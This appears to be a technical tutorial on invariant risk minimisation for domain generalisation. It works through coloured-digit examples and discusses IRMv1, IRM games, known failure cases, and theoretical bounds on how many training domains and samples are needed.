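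With squared error or the usual classification loss, the best classifier outputs the average label given the features. Features therefore pass the test when E[Y | φ(X) = h] is the same in every domain, for each feature value h that the domains share. On the coloured digits, if red goes with positive labels, a red image is positive 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, so colour fails. Shape passes because it agrees with the label 75% of the time in both. If the loss only counted wrong answers, colour would pass too, because "red means positive" would be the best colour rule in both training domains.

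Class-conditional matching can also detect the colour shortcut, but it compares the features given the label, whereas IRM compares the label given the features. IRM would therefore allow smoking as a feature in the earlier example, where class-conditional matching would discourage it. The reverse can happen when the label causes the features. Suppose a sign on a scan appears in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones at every hospital, so class-conditional matching would allow it. A patient with the sign is ill 80% of the time where half of the patients are ill, but 97% of the time where 90% are, so IRM would penalise the sign.

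### The two-level problem

Arjovsky and colleagues write the aim as a constrained problem:

minimise over φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘φ)

subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e in E

The upper level minimises the total risk, as ERM does. The lower level restricts the choice to features and classifiers that satisfy the invariance condition. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) stresses that, at the lower level, the same classifier must minimise the loss in each domain separately, rather than the average loss.

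The problem is hard because one minimisation is nested inside another. To check a candidate featuriser, we would have to find the best classifier for each domain and see whether one classifier is best in all of them. Each update to the featuriser changes those best classifiers, so we would have to repeat the search every time.

### Deriving IRMv1

The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. Penalising the distance between w and the best classifier for each domain works badly, because that distance depends on how the featuriser scales its outputs. Suppose the featuriser outputs shape and colour, with colour multiplied by a number c. The best weight on the second output is proportional to 1/c, so it grows without limit as c approaches 0, even though c = 0 removes colour and is the solution we want. When c is large, the weight is close to 0 even though the classifier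 still uses colour.

Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far w is from satisfying the condition for a minimum, which is that the gradient of the risk with respect to w is zero. For a linear classifier and squared error, half of that gradient is

E[φ(X)φ(X)ᵀ]w − E[φ(X)Y]

The gradient's squared length changes smoothly with both φ and w. A domain's risk is convex in w, so the gradient is zero only when w is optimal for that domain.

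As with CORAL, the model could still make the penalty arbitrarily small without changing any prediction, by shrinking the features and enlarging the classifier's weights. Holding w fixed and training only the featuriser prevents this. In principle, this does not limit the predictions the model can make, because the featuriser can absorb any invertible change to the classifier.

The fixed classifier can even be the single number 1. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a predictor with weights v can be split into features and a classifier that is optimal in every domain exactly when

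v · ∇Rₑ(v) = 0 for every e

The left-hand side is the derivative of the risk when we multiply the whole prediction by a number w and evaluate at w = 1. The featuriser now outputs the prediction itself, and the objective becomes

Σₑ [Rₑ(φ) + λgₑ²], where gₑ = ∂Rₑ(w·φ)/∂w at w = 1

The number w is never trained. It is used only to test whether scaling all the predictions in a domain up or down would reduce the risk there.

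### The penalty on the coloured digits

With one feature x and the prediction b·x, the risk of the scaled prediction is w²b² − 2wbm + 1, where m is the feature's correlation with the label. Its derivative at w = 1 is

g = 2b(b − m)

ERM on colour gives b = 0.7. In the 90% domain, where m = 0.8, the gradient is 2(0.7)(−0.1) = −0.14, so larger predictions would reduce the risk. In the 80% domain, where m = 0.6, the gradient is +0.14, so smaller predictions would reduce it. The two gradients cancel in the pooled loss, so ERM settles on b = 0.7. The penalty adds their squares, which gives 0.0196 + 0.0196 = 0.0392. For shape at b = 0.5, both gradients and the penalty are zero.

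A model that uses both features predicts a·shape + c·colour. The correlation between shape and colour is 0.4 in the first domain and 0.3 in the second, so the two gradients are zero when

a² + c² + 0.8ac − 0.5a − 0.8c = 0

a² + c² + 0.6ac − 0.5a − 0.6c = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.2c(a − 1) = 0, so either c = 0 or a = 1. But a = 1 would require c² = −0.5, which is impossible. So c = 0, and a is either 0.5, which gives the shape predictor, or 0, which predicts zero for every image. Each equation describes an ellipse, and the two ellipses meet only at these two points. The risk term favours the shape predictor.

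At a finite λ the penalty only discourages colour. Minimising the objective at several values gives:

| λ | Weight on shape | Weight on colour | Average training risk | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Limit as λ grows | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The sign of the prediction follows colour until λ reaches about 20 and shape after that, so test accuracy jumps from 10% to 75%. But at λ = 100 the test risk is still higher than 1, the risk of always predicting zero. Removing most of the influence of colour takes a λ in the thousands, because the gradients differ only slightly between the domains and squaring makes a small difference even smaller. The improvement in accuracy also depends on the numbers in the example. Kamath and colleagues found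 other correlations for which IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does.

Small batches also cause a problem, because their gradients are noisy and squaring a noisy gradient gives too large a value on average. With 32 images from one domain, the squared gradient for shape at b = 0.5 averages 0.023, although its true value is zero. That is more than the true value of 0.0196 for colour at b = 0.7. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore draw two separate batches from the same domain and multiply their gradients. The errors in the two batches are independent, so the product is correct on average.

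### The causal motivation

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate IRM with a system in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

One training domain has σ² = 10 and the other has σ² = 20. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both domains. Regressing Y on X₂ alone gives 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. With both variables, the coefficient on X₂ is 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second, and the coefficient on X₁ is below 0.1, so ERM relies almost entirely on X₂, which is an effect of Y. If someone sets X₂ to a million, ERM's predictions become useless, while the regression on X₁ is unaffected.

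Feature matching would reject X₁ because its variance differs between the domains. Invariant causal prediction, the earlier method that searches through sets of variables, would also reject X₁ because it requires the regression errors to have the same distribution in every domain, and here their variance doubles. IRM accepts X₁ because it requires only the average of Y given the features to stay the same across domains.

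They also state a general result about all interventions that leave the average of Y given its direct causes unchanged and keep the noise in Y within fixed limits. A predictor is invariant across all the resulting domains if and only if it uses just the direct causes of Y, and this predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), adds that when only some of these interventions can occur, other predictors may also be invariant. The coloured digits fit this causal setting because the label comes from the shape plus noise and the colour comes from the label.

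Many image datasets may not need invariant risk minimisation. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label pictures, the picture causes the label, so the relation between them is often stable and ERM has a good chance of working. They expect invariance to help more in tasks such as predicting the result of a tumour biopsy from an X-ray.

### The guarantee for linear models

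The causal result concerns all possible domains, but training uses only a few. The thesis shows that if the label probabilities given the features differ by at most δ between any two possible domains, and the loss never exceeds C, then the expected loss in a new domain is at most the largest expected training loss for any feature value, plus Cδ. Nobody can measure δ, because it covers domains that are not in the data. A guarantee therefore needs assumptions under which invariance in the training domains extends to the rest.

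Arjovsky and colleagues prove a result for linear models. They assume that the label is a linear function of some hidden stable variables, plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of those variables. The d inputs are a linear mixture of the stable variables and other variables, which may be correlated with the noise in any way. They also assume that some linear map recovers the stable variables from the inputs.

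Let the featuriser be a matrix of rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent directions of the input. If the number of training domains exceeds

d − r + d/r

and the domains differ enough, a classifier that is optimal on these features in every training domain is optimal on them in every possible domain. The formal version of "differ enough" is linear general position. It says that, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

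E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε]

from the training domains must span more than d − r dimensions, where ε is the noise in the label. Two random halves of one dataset do not count as two domains, because they have the same distribution. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable may create differences, but it can also destroy the stable relation.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the learned predictor differs from the true stable one, and let x be the difference in their weights. For the learned predictor to be optimal in a domain, the featuriser must map that domain's vector to zero. But these vectors span more than d − r dimensions, and a featuriser of rank r can map only d − r dimensions to zero, so the two predictors must be the same.

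The theorem requires more than 12 domains for inputs with 20 dimensions and a featuriser of rank 10, and more than 783 for a two-colour image of 14 × 14 pixels and a featuriser of rank 1. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, and their simulations support this view. They generated data with ten causes and ten effects of the label, and trained on only three domains. They tested eight variants of this setup, some of which had hidden common causes or scrambled inputs. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight, usually with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's.

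The theorem also doesn't cover the coloured digits because, as Kamath and colleagues note, randomly flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise. The thesis proves a separate result for problems of this type, in which a binary label has a hidden discrete cause and a hidden binary effect, and the image fully determines both. Two training domains are then enough for almost every pair of colour rates. But the result requires the full label probabilities given the features to match across domains, which is stricter than the gradient condition in IRMv1. For another linear model, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that the number of domains must exceed the number of shortcut dimensions.

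### The original Coloured MNIST experiment

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on the two training domains of Coloured MNIST, with these accuracies:

| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 came within about six points of the network trained without colour, but lost 16.6 points of training accuracy, much as the worked example suggested. Invariance was still imperfect, particularly for the most extreme predictions, where there were few examples for estimating the difference between domains.

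The settings, which Ramé and colleagues list, were unusual: 501 epochs, batches of 25,000 images (half of the training data), and a penalty weight that jumped to about 91,257 after 190 epochs. The worked example helps to explain why the jump came so late. With shape alone, the penalty is 8b²(b − 0.5)², which is zero at b = 0 and b = 0.5 and has a hump between them. For any λ above 8, the objective has a second, worse minimum near b = 0. At λ = 1,000 this minimum is at b = 0.0005, and gradient descent that starts there will not cross the hump. Training with a weak penalty moves b past the hump before the penalty weight jumps.

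Networks can get stuck in the same way. An independent reproduction, *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, eventually exceeded 70% accuracy in training and 60% at test, but its results depended heavily on the random seed. When the penalty was too strong, the network gave the same output for every image and accuracy stayed at 50%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also found that it is critical when the penalty is increased. Results were best when the increase came after roughly 100 epochs, and the experiments suggested raising the penalty when the model starts to overfit the training domains.

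The way Arjovsky and colleagues chose these settings weakens the result further. They ran 50 random trials and, according to Kamath and colleagues, kept the one whose lowest accuracy across the training and test domains was highest. The test domain therefore helped to select the model, but in real domain generalisation no test data is available for this. Kamath and colleagues repeated the task with squared error and 100 random draws of the settings. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, so its advantage did not come entirely from selection. But choosing a model by its training objective would have given a notably worse test loss than always predicting zero. The 66.9% test accuracy shows that a network can learn to ignore colour from two domains, but not how to find the right settings without test data.

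### IRM games

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, solve the two-level problem without a gradient penalty. They give each training domain its own classifier and use the average of the classifiers to make every prediction. They update the classifiers in turn, changing each one to reduce the risk of the averaged prediction on its own domain's data while the others stay fixed. An equilibrium is a set of classifiers in which changing any one alone cannot lower the risk on its domain.

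Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averaged predictors at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors. The proof assumes that adding two allowed classifiers or multiplying one by a number always gives another allowed classifier. Suppose some classifier w′ is better than the average for one domain. With n domains, that domain can change its own classifier to n·w′ minus the sum of the others, which makes the average equal to w′ and lowers the domain's risk. The starting point was therefore not an equilibrium. Conversely, if the average is already the best classifier in every domain, no domain can gain by changing. The argument also covers non-linear classifiers, which IRMv1 does not.

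For shape, the best average weight is 0.5 in both domains, so any two weights that add up to 1 are an equilibrium. For colour, the best average is 0.8 in the 90% domain and 0.6 in the 80% domain, so there is no equilibrium. If both weights start at 0.7 and are updated in turn, the 90% domain's weight rises to 0.9, the 80% domain's falls to 0.3, the first then rises to 1.3 and the second falls to −0.1. The weights keep moving apart while the average alternates between 0.8 and 0.6.

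The experiments showed similar oscillations. On a coloured version of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, training accuracy moved between about 88%, when the model relied on colour, and 75%, when it mostly did not. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the low-accuracy state, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. On a real task, it may not be obvious that the less accurate state is better.

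They tested one version that also trained the featuriser and one that gave the classifiers the whole image. Test accuracies, with standard deviations over ten runs, were:

| Dataset | Whole image | Trained featuriser | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 59.9 ± 2.7% | 49.1 ± 3.4% | 62.8 ± 9.6% |
| Coloured Fashion-MNIST | 69.3 ± 5.8% | 70.2 ± 1.5% | 55.3 ± 12.4% |
| Coloured dSprites (simple shapes) | 48.6 ± 3.1% | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 51.8 ± 6.0% |
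| Fashion-MNIST with noise patches | 62.0 ± 2.0% | 61.5 ± 0.5% | 63.9 ± 11.0% |

The games varied less between runs than IRMv1, but they were clearly more accurate only on Coloured Fashion-MNIST. Low variance is little advantage on dSprites, where accuracy is close to random guessing.

The theory gives little support to the whole-image version on these tasks. Ahuja and colleagues justify fixing the featuriser by considering only invertible featurisers, which cannot discard colour. No classifier given both shape and colour is optimal in both training domains, so there is no equilibrium when classifiers are unrestricted. The 59.9% on Coloured MNIST therefore comes more from the oscillations and the stopping rule than from the equivalence theorem.

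### What one training step needs

IRMv1 needs simultaneous access and labels in every domain. Each step goes as follows.

1. Send the current weights to every domain.
2. In each domain, compute the risk Rₑ and the gradient gₑ, using two separate batches for the penalty.
3. Differentiate Rₑ + λgₑ² with respect to the model's weights.
4. Add up the results from all the domains and update the weights.

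The penalty is a sum of one term per domain, and the terms share only the model's weights. IRMv1 never compares images or feature vectors from different domains, so it does not need pooled access. Each hospital could compute its own term locally and send only the derivative from step 3, which has one number per model weight.

The domains must all use the same weights because a model fitted to a single domain has no penalty there. If the two sites in the running example trained separate colour models, one would reach b = 0.8 and the other b = 0.6, and both penalties would be zero. The penalty appears only when both sites evaluate a shared value, and at the average of 0.7 it is 0.0392.

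Training on the domains one after another fails for the same reason. When the colour model starts training on the second domain, its penalty is initially 0.1024, but it can remove the penalty by changing b from 0.8 to 0.6 while still using colour. Alesiani and colleagues developed a version of IRM for domains that arrive in sequence.

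## Where invariant risk minimisation fails, and how many domains it needs

On the coloured digits, the gradient conditions of IRMv1 exclude every linear predictor that uses colour. But Kamath and colleagues found that the same conditions also allow predictors that use colour when fewer labels are wrong.

### A two-bit task in which IRMv1 keeps colour

Suppose shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every domain, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one training domain and 75% in the other. The correlation with the label is then 0.8 for shape, and 0.6 and 0.5 for colour. Shape is now the better predictor as well as the stable one, so the task looks easier than before. For the prediction a·shape + c·colour, the two gradients are zero when

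a² + c² + 0.96ac − 0.8a − 0.6c = 0

a² + c² + 0.80ac − 0.8a − 0.5c = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives c(0.16a − 0.1) = 0, so either c = 0 or a = 0.625. If c = 0, the solution is the shape predictor (a = 0.8) or the zero predictor. If a = 0.625, the other terms in c cancel, leaving c² = 0.109, so c is 0.331 or −0.331.

| Predictor | Weights (shape, colour) | 80% domain | 75% domain | Test domain (10%) |
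|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Shape only | 0.80, 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1, as λ grows | 0.625, 0.331 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

(Kamath and colleagues list an ERM test risk equivalent to 0.56 here, but the predictor they give has a risk of 0.61.)

The predictor in the last row has a lower training risk than shape alone, so it minimises the IRMv1 objective when λ is very large. Strengthening the penalty raises the weight on colour from 0.25 to 0.33 and makes the test risk higher than ERM's. This harms the model's confidence but not its accuracy. All three predictors give shape the larger weight, so their signs follow shape and they are right 90% of the time in every domain.

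IRMv1 misses the problem because it only checks whether multiplying all the predictions by one number would reduce the risk. When an image's shape suggests a positive label and its colour suggests a negative one, the average label is 0.38 in the first domain and 0.50 in the second, but the model predicts 0.29 in both, which is too low. When both cues are positive, the averages are 0.95 and 0.93 and the model predicts 0.96, which is too high. The two errors cancel in the gradient. The full IRM problem compares the average label separately for each feature value, so it rejects this predictor and selects shape.

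More training domains don't necessarily help. A predictor's gradient is a linear function of colour's error rate, so if it is zero at two rates, it is zero at every rate. The false solution therefore passes the test in every possible domain, including the reversed one. Shape has the lower training risk only if colour's average error rate is between about 29% and 71%.

If m is shape's correlation with the label, the extra solutions have a = 1/(2m) and c² = 1/2 − 1/(4m²). They exist only when m² > 1/2, so either fewer than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the labels must disagree with shape. With the usual classification loss, Kamath and colleagues found the same kind of failure when the noise was below 7.7%.

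The failure was milder in actual networks. On coloured images with these error rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, whereas the analysis predicts a higher loss for IRMv1. The failure was clearer in a network that processed the greyscale image and the colour in separate branches.

### Two ways to exclude the false solution

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a different condition, called MRI, which requires the average prediction for each label to be the same in every domain. In the two-bit task, the false solution violates this condition because its average prediction for positive images is 0.70 in one domain and 0.67 in the other. Predicting from shape satisfies it, with an average of 0.64 in both. On one coloured-digit task, MRI reached a test loss of 0.29, compared with 0.47 for IRMv1 with the same optimiser and 0.24 for an ideal reference model. On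 another, MRI reached 0.64, while IRMv1 reached 0.69, the same loss as giving both labels a probability of one half.

MRI is similar to class-conditional matching because it compares average predictions within each class. It therefore has the same weakness when the stable features cause the label, as in the smoking example.

In 2021, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues proposed another repair, an information-bottleneck constraint that limits how much information the features can carry. It is meant for cases where the stable features determine the label completely. If shape were always right, the rule "take the sign of shape + 0.9·colour" would also make no errors in training, since shape always outweighs colour. It would fail if the test images had colours twice as strong. IRM does not rule it out, because it is already optimal in every training domain. The constraint favours shape alone, which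 has lower entropy than the combination.

An entropy limit of one bit would also solve the two-bit task, because the shape predictor has two equally likely outputs while the false solution has four possible outputs. But in practice the method penalises the variance of the features as a substitute for entropy. If this penalty applies to the prediction itself, no penalty weight γ selects the shape predictor. Every predictor that satisfies the gradient conditions has a risk of 1 − V, where V is the variance of its predictions, so adding a penalty γV gives a total of 1 − (1 − γ)V. The false solution has the largest variance, so it minimises this total when γ is below 1, and the zero predictor minimises it when γ is above 1.

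### A stable feature can still be a poor choice

The full IRM problem also has a weakness, because several features may be stable and IRM chooses between them by training risk. Kamath and colleagues constructed a task with two features, x₁ and x₂, that take the values −1, 0 and 1. Given either feature alone, the average label is 0.3 times that feature's value in every domain, but the relation between the label and the pair changes between domains, so IRM must choose one feature.

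The first feature, x₁, is 0 a third of the time in every domain. The second, x₂, is 0 with probability 1/3 + 2θ, where θ depends on the domain and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. Predicting from x₁ has a risk of 0.94 in every domain, while predicting from x₂ has a risk of 0.94 + 0.18θ. If θ is negative in all the training domains, IRM yields a model that predicts from x₂. In a new domain with θ close to 1/3, x₂ is almost always 0 and the model does no better than always predicting zero. A model that relies on a medical test could fail in the same way if the test's results mean the same thing everywhere but one hospital hardly ever orders it.

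Requiring the joint distribution of features and labels to match across domains would exclude x₂, but no features can satisfy that requirement when the domains have different shares of each label.

Sampling error can also make IRMv1 fail. Kamath and colleagues took three domains in which shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time and colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They then changed these rates by half a percentage point or less, to imitate the errors in a finite dataset. At moderate λ, IRMv1 gave similar predictors for the exact and altered rates. At high λ, IRMv1 with the altered rates abruptly switched to predicting zero for every image, because no useful predictor satisfied all three conditions exactly. A larger dataset allows a larger λ, but they knew of no principled way to choose λ.

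### More shortcuts than domains

Colour is the only shortcut in the running example, but real images may contain many. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Elan Rosenfeld, Pradeep Ravikumar and Andrej Risteski, studies how many domains IRM needs when there are many shortcuts. In their model, the label is +1 or −1 with fixed probabilities. Each stable feature equals its mean times the label, plus Gaussian noise, with the same mean and variance in every domain. The shortcut features follow the same pattern, but their means and variance change between domains. The classifier observes some mixture of all these features.

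When the mixture is linear, whether IRM avoids shortcuts depends on how the number of training domains, E, compares with the number of shortcut dimensions, d. If E > d, then except in degenerate cases, any linear featuriser that satisfies the IRM condition with a non-trivial classifier does not use the shortcuts. If E ≤ d and the shortcut means are linearly independent, some featuriser that uses shortcuts also satisfies the condition, and it has a lower risk than the best predictor based only on stable features. IRM therefore produces a predictor that relies on shortcuts, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

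For example, suppose there are two training domains and two shortcuts, colour and brightness, each with independent noise of variance 1. For positive images, their means are (2, 1) in the first domain and (1, 2) in the second, and negative images have the opposite signs. The best weights on the two features are (4, 2) in the first domain and (2, 4) in the second, so the pair fails IRM's test. But their sum has a mean of 3 for positive images, −3 for negative ones and a variance of 2 in both domains. The best weight on the sum is therefore 3 in both, and it passes. The sign of the sum gives the right label 98% of the time in training, but if the means for positive images become (−2, −1) at test, and those for negative images (2, 1), it gives the wrong label 98% of the time. The sum would also pass under class-conditional matching and MRI.

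Adding a third training domain with means (1, 1) reveals the problem, because the best weight on the sum in that domain is 2. No combination of the two shortcuts then passes in all three domains. In general, each domain adds one equation that the combined shortcut must satisfy, and the number of shortcuts determines how many equations it can satisfy at once.

This threshold is lower than the one in Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem, which depends on the total number of input dimensions, but it is still hard to meet for images. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more shortcut dimensions than training domains. They also show that a predictor using only shortcuts can satisfy the IRM condition and make fewer errors than the stable predictor in every training domain where the combined shortcut is strong enough.

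### A non-linear model that passes in training and fails elsewhere

If the featuriser can be non-linear, an almost perfect score on the penalty may be a poor guide to performance in new domains. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a featuriser that outputs only the stable features when an example's shortcut features lie close to the training domains' means. Otherwise, it outputs all the features, and the classifier uses the shortcuts just as ERM would.

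Almost every training example falls in the first region, so the penalty is close to zero. Suppose there are 100 shortcut dimensions with noise of variance 1, so a typical example is about 10 units from its domain's mean. For one choice of the region's size, at most about 4 training examples in a million fall outside it. Suppose also that there are two training domains, and that a new domain's mean is at least 34 units from both training means and from their negatives. At least 98% of the new domain's examples then fall outside the region, so the model behaves like ERM on nearly all of them. If the shortcuts reverse strongly enough in the new domain, the model's error rate there exceeds 95%.

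The result also applies to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on differences between the domains' risks. However, it proves only that such a featuriser exists, not that gradient descent would find it, and the authors did not train a network to look for one. Kamath and colleagues also note that the example relies on training domains that barely overlap, which lets the featuriser memorise where those domains lie. Still, a near-zero penalty does not guarantee that a flexible network will ignore shortcuts in a distant domain.

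### When the full problem gives the best worst case

*Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2024) proves a positive result without assuming linear or Gaussian data. It divides the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂. The distribution of the label given X₁ is fixed, and the possible domains include every distribution consistent with that, so X₂ may have any relation to the label, including a completely reversed one. The paper also uses a stricter definition of invariance than the original, requiring the whole distribution of the label given the features to stay the same, not just its average.

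For squared error, a solution to the full two-level problem then has the lowest possible worst-case risk if four conditions hold:

1. Any continuous featuriser that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains.
2. The training domains together cover every possible value of X₁.
3. The feature space has at least as many dimensions as X₁.
4. The label has a density given X₁ that varies continuously.

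For classification, they replace the last condition with the requirement that every value of X₁ leaves at least two labels possible.

The main step is to show that an invariant featuriser can depend only on X₁. The proof, which also appears in the 2023 version of the paper, is by contradiction. In the digit example, with the shape held fixed, positive images are red and negative images green in one domain, and the colours are swapped in another. If a featuriser distinguished red from green, its output would have opposite relations to the label in the two domains, so it couldn't be invariant.

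This rules out the poor choice between x₁ and x₂ above, because the possible domains include ones in which x₂ has no stable relation to the label. The objection about too few domains still stands, because the first condition assumes that the training domains reveal every false invariance, and this fails when there are more shortcuts than domains. Toyota and Fukumizu leave open when that condition holds in their setting. They also assume an exact solution to the full problem, so the theorem doesn't support IRMv1.

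### Large networks, batch size and evaluation

A large network can make the penalty useless by memorising the training data. If it predicts every training label exactly, the risk and its gradient are zero in every domain, whichever features it uses. Two variants from 2022 try to prevent this. Bayesian IRM, by Lin and colleagues, computes the penalty over a distribution of classifiers instead of a single fitted one. Sparse IRM, by Zhou and colleagues, restricts the network to a sparse set of features, which reduces its capacity to memorise.

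Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, compared these variants on Coloured MNIST with networks of different widths. Nearly all the IRM methods lost accuracy when the hidden layers had more than the usual 390 units. With 800 or more units, the Bayesian and sparse versions were among the three that held up best. Neither version adds information about the domains, so neither can remove a shortcut that is stable across all the training data. On the PACS benchmark, both were slightly less accurate than ERM.

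Zhang and colleagues also found a simpler source of error, which is that most earlier experiments on Coloured MNIST used all 50,000 training images in every step. Smaller batches add noise, which can help training escape poor local minima, such as the one near zero in the worked example. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 1,024 and measured accuracy in 19 test domains, where colour's error rate ranged from 5% to 95%. The gap below is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst of these domains, in percentage points.

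| Method | Full batch: average | Full batch: gap | Small batch: average | Small batch: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 67.1% | 3.4 | 68.3% | 2.0 |
| IRM games | 65.7% | 8.8 | 67.7% | 1.7 |
| Bayesian IRM | 67.9% | 3.8 | 68.7% | 1.4 |
| Sparse IRM | 67.7% | 3.7 | 68.8% | 1.7 |

ERM averaged 49.2% with a gap of 90.7 points, and a network trained on greyscale images averaged 73.4%. Smaller batches improved every method, but all of them still scored below the greyscale network. With smaller batches, the methods also scored so similarly that the choice between them hardly mattered on this task.

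A batch can still be too small, as in the earlier calculation with 32 images per domain. With 512 per domain, the noise in the squared gradient for shape falls to about 0.0014, well below the 0.0196 signal from colour.

Testing in several domains matters because the usual single test domain can give a misleading ranking of methods. With full batches, the IRM games method beat IRMv1 when colour indicated the wrong label 90% of the time, but IRMv1 did better when colour was wrong less than 40% of the time. A method that depends slightly on the reversed colour can look better in the reversed domain than one that ignores colour.

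Zhang and colleagues' own variant, BLOC-IRM, fits a separate classifier to each domain, averages them, and penalises each domain's gradient at the average. In the running example, the colour classifiers would have weights of 0.8 and 0.6. At their average of 0.7, the gradients are −0.2 and 0.2, so the penalty is 0.08. The shape classifiers would both have a weight of 0.5, so there would be no penalty. Unlike IRM games, the method produces a single classifier that should suit every domain.

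BLOC-IRM beat ERM by 0.4 percentage points on PACS and by 1.0 on a face dataset with hair colour as the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues also report improvements on Kamath and colleagues' failure cases. But if the classifier is linear, the false solution in the two-bit task still has a penalty of zero, because the best multiplier for its predictions is 1 in each domain and the average is therefore also 1.

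### How many domains are enough?

The number of domains IRM needs depends on how the training domains are related to the new ones. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear model, it needs more training domains than there are shortcut dimensions. Kamath and colleagues show that almost any two domains are enough to find all the invariances in the full IRM problem if the inputs take finitely many values and a parameter controls the domains through an analytic function. The values of such a function over a small range determine it everywhere. Kamath and colleagues' general proof for IRMv1 needs a continuous range of training domains, although two are enough to find all of IRMv1's solutions in the two-bit task.

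Ordinary continuity across domains doesn't guarantee that a feature that is stable in the training domains will be stable in others. Kamath and colleagues describe a family of domains in which shape is wrong 10% of the time while colour's error rate rises from 0 to 30%. Colour's error rate then stays fixed and shape's begins to change. Even infinitely many domains from the first part would not reveal that shape becomes unreliable in the second.

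Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that the training domains and future domains are random draws from the same collection, and that at least one available classifier performs reasonably well on every domain. They assume nothing else about how the domains are related. They aim to keep the error rate below a threshold τ in all but a small fraction of new domains.

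The number of domains needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, which measures how freely the available classifiers can succeed on some domains and fail on others. Given an error threshold τ and a margin α between success and failure, the classifiers shatter a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set into two groups, some classifier has an error below τ − α on each domain in the first group and above τ on each domain in the second. The dimension D is the size of the largest set they shatter. If all the classifiers succeed on every domain, D is zero, however complex the classifiers are.

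The upper bound applies to a method that chooses the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over the training domains. With n domains and enough data from each, the fraction of new domains on which it fails is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

The best classifier must beat the threshold τ by α plus an allowance for errors in measuring each domain's error rate. Ordinary ERM has no such guarantee. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, one classifier is wrong 30% of the time on every domain, and another is never wrong on half of the domains but wrong 50% of the time on the rest. ERM chooses the second because its average error is 25%, although it is no better than guessing on half of the domains.

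The lower bound applies to any learner, including IRM. With n domains, no method can guarantee a failure fraction below a constant times (D + log(1/δ))/n, with this bound capped at a constant. The proof uses a slightly larger family of domains and a stricter error threshold, so some particular families may still allow better results. IRM can need fewer domains only if there is extra structure it can exploit.

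Suppose the only available classifiers in the running example are "follow shape" and "follow colour". Two classifiers can't shatter two domains, since that would require four patterns of success and failure, so D is at most 1. The worst-case method still chooses colour after seeing the two training domains, because colour's highest error there is 20% and shape's is 25%. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee doesn't cover a reversed domain that is rare or absent in the collection. If 10% of the domains were reversed, it would take 22 random draws to have at least a 90% chance of seeing one. IRM is instead designed to use the difference between colour's errors in the two training domains, 10% and 20%, as a sign that colour might reverse.

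Dwork and colleagues also bound D in terms of the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is. D is at most a constant times the VC dimension times log(1/α). For deep networks this bound is much larger than the number of domains in most benchmarks, although D itself may be far smaller.

### How many samples does each domain need?

Two papers from September 2026 look at limited data within each domain. Both are about training on pooled data, not IRM, and neither paper's main theorem holds as stated.

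*How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng, 2026) assumes a bounded loss, a finite VC dimension and labels that are not too close to random, but allows each domain to have its own best classifier. It derives a requirement of A/E + B samples per domain on average, where E is the number of domains. With the paper's example settings and a target error of 0.1, A is about 921 and B is 50. Two domains would need about 511 samples each and ten would need about 142 each, but adding more domains would never reduce the requirement below 50.

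Separate classifiers trained on each domain have an average training loss no higher than that of one classifier trained on all the domains, but the proof claims the reverse. If two domains give opposite labels to the same inputs, separate classifiers can be perfect, while any single classifier is wrong half the time on average, however much data there is. The stated requirement also leaves out a positive term from Zheng's inequality. Including it would give about 1,019 samples per domain in the two-domain case. The trade-off between domains and samples may be real, but these figures are not a reliable guide to collecting data.

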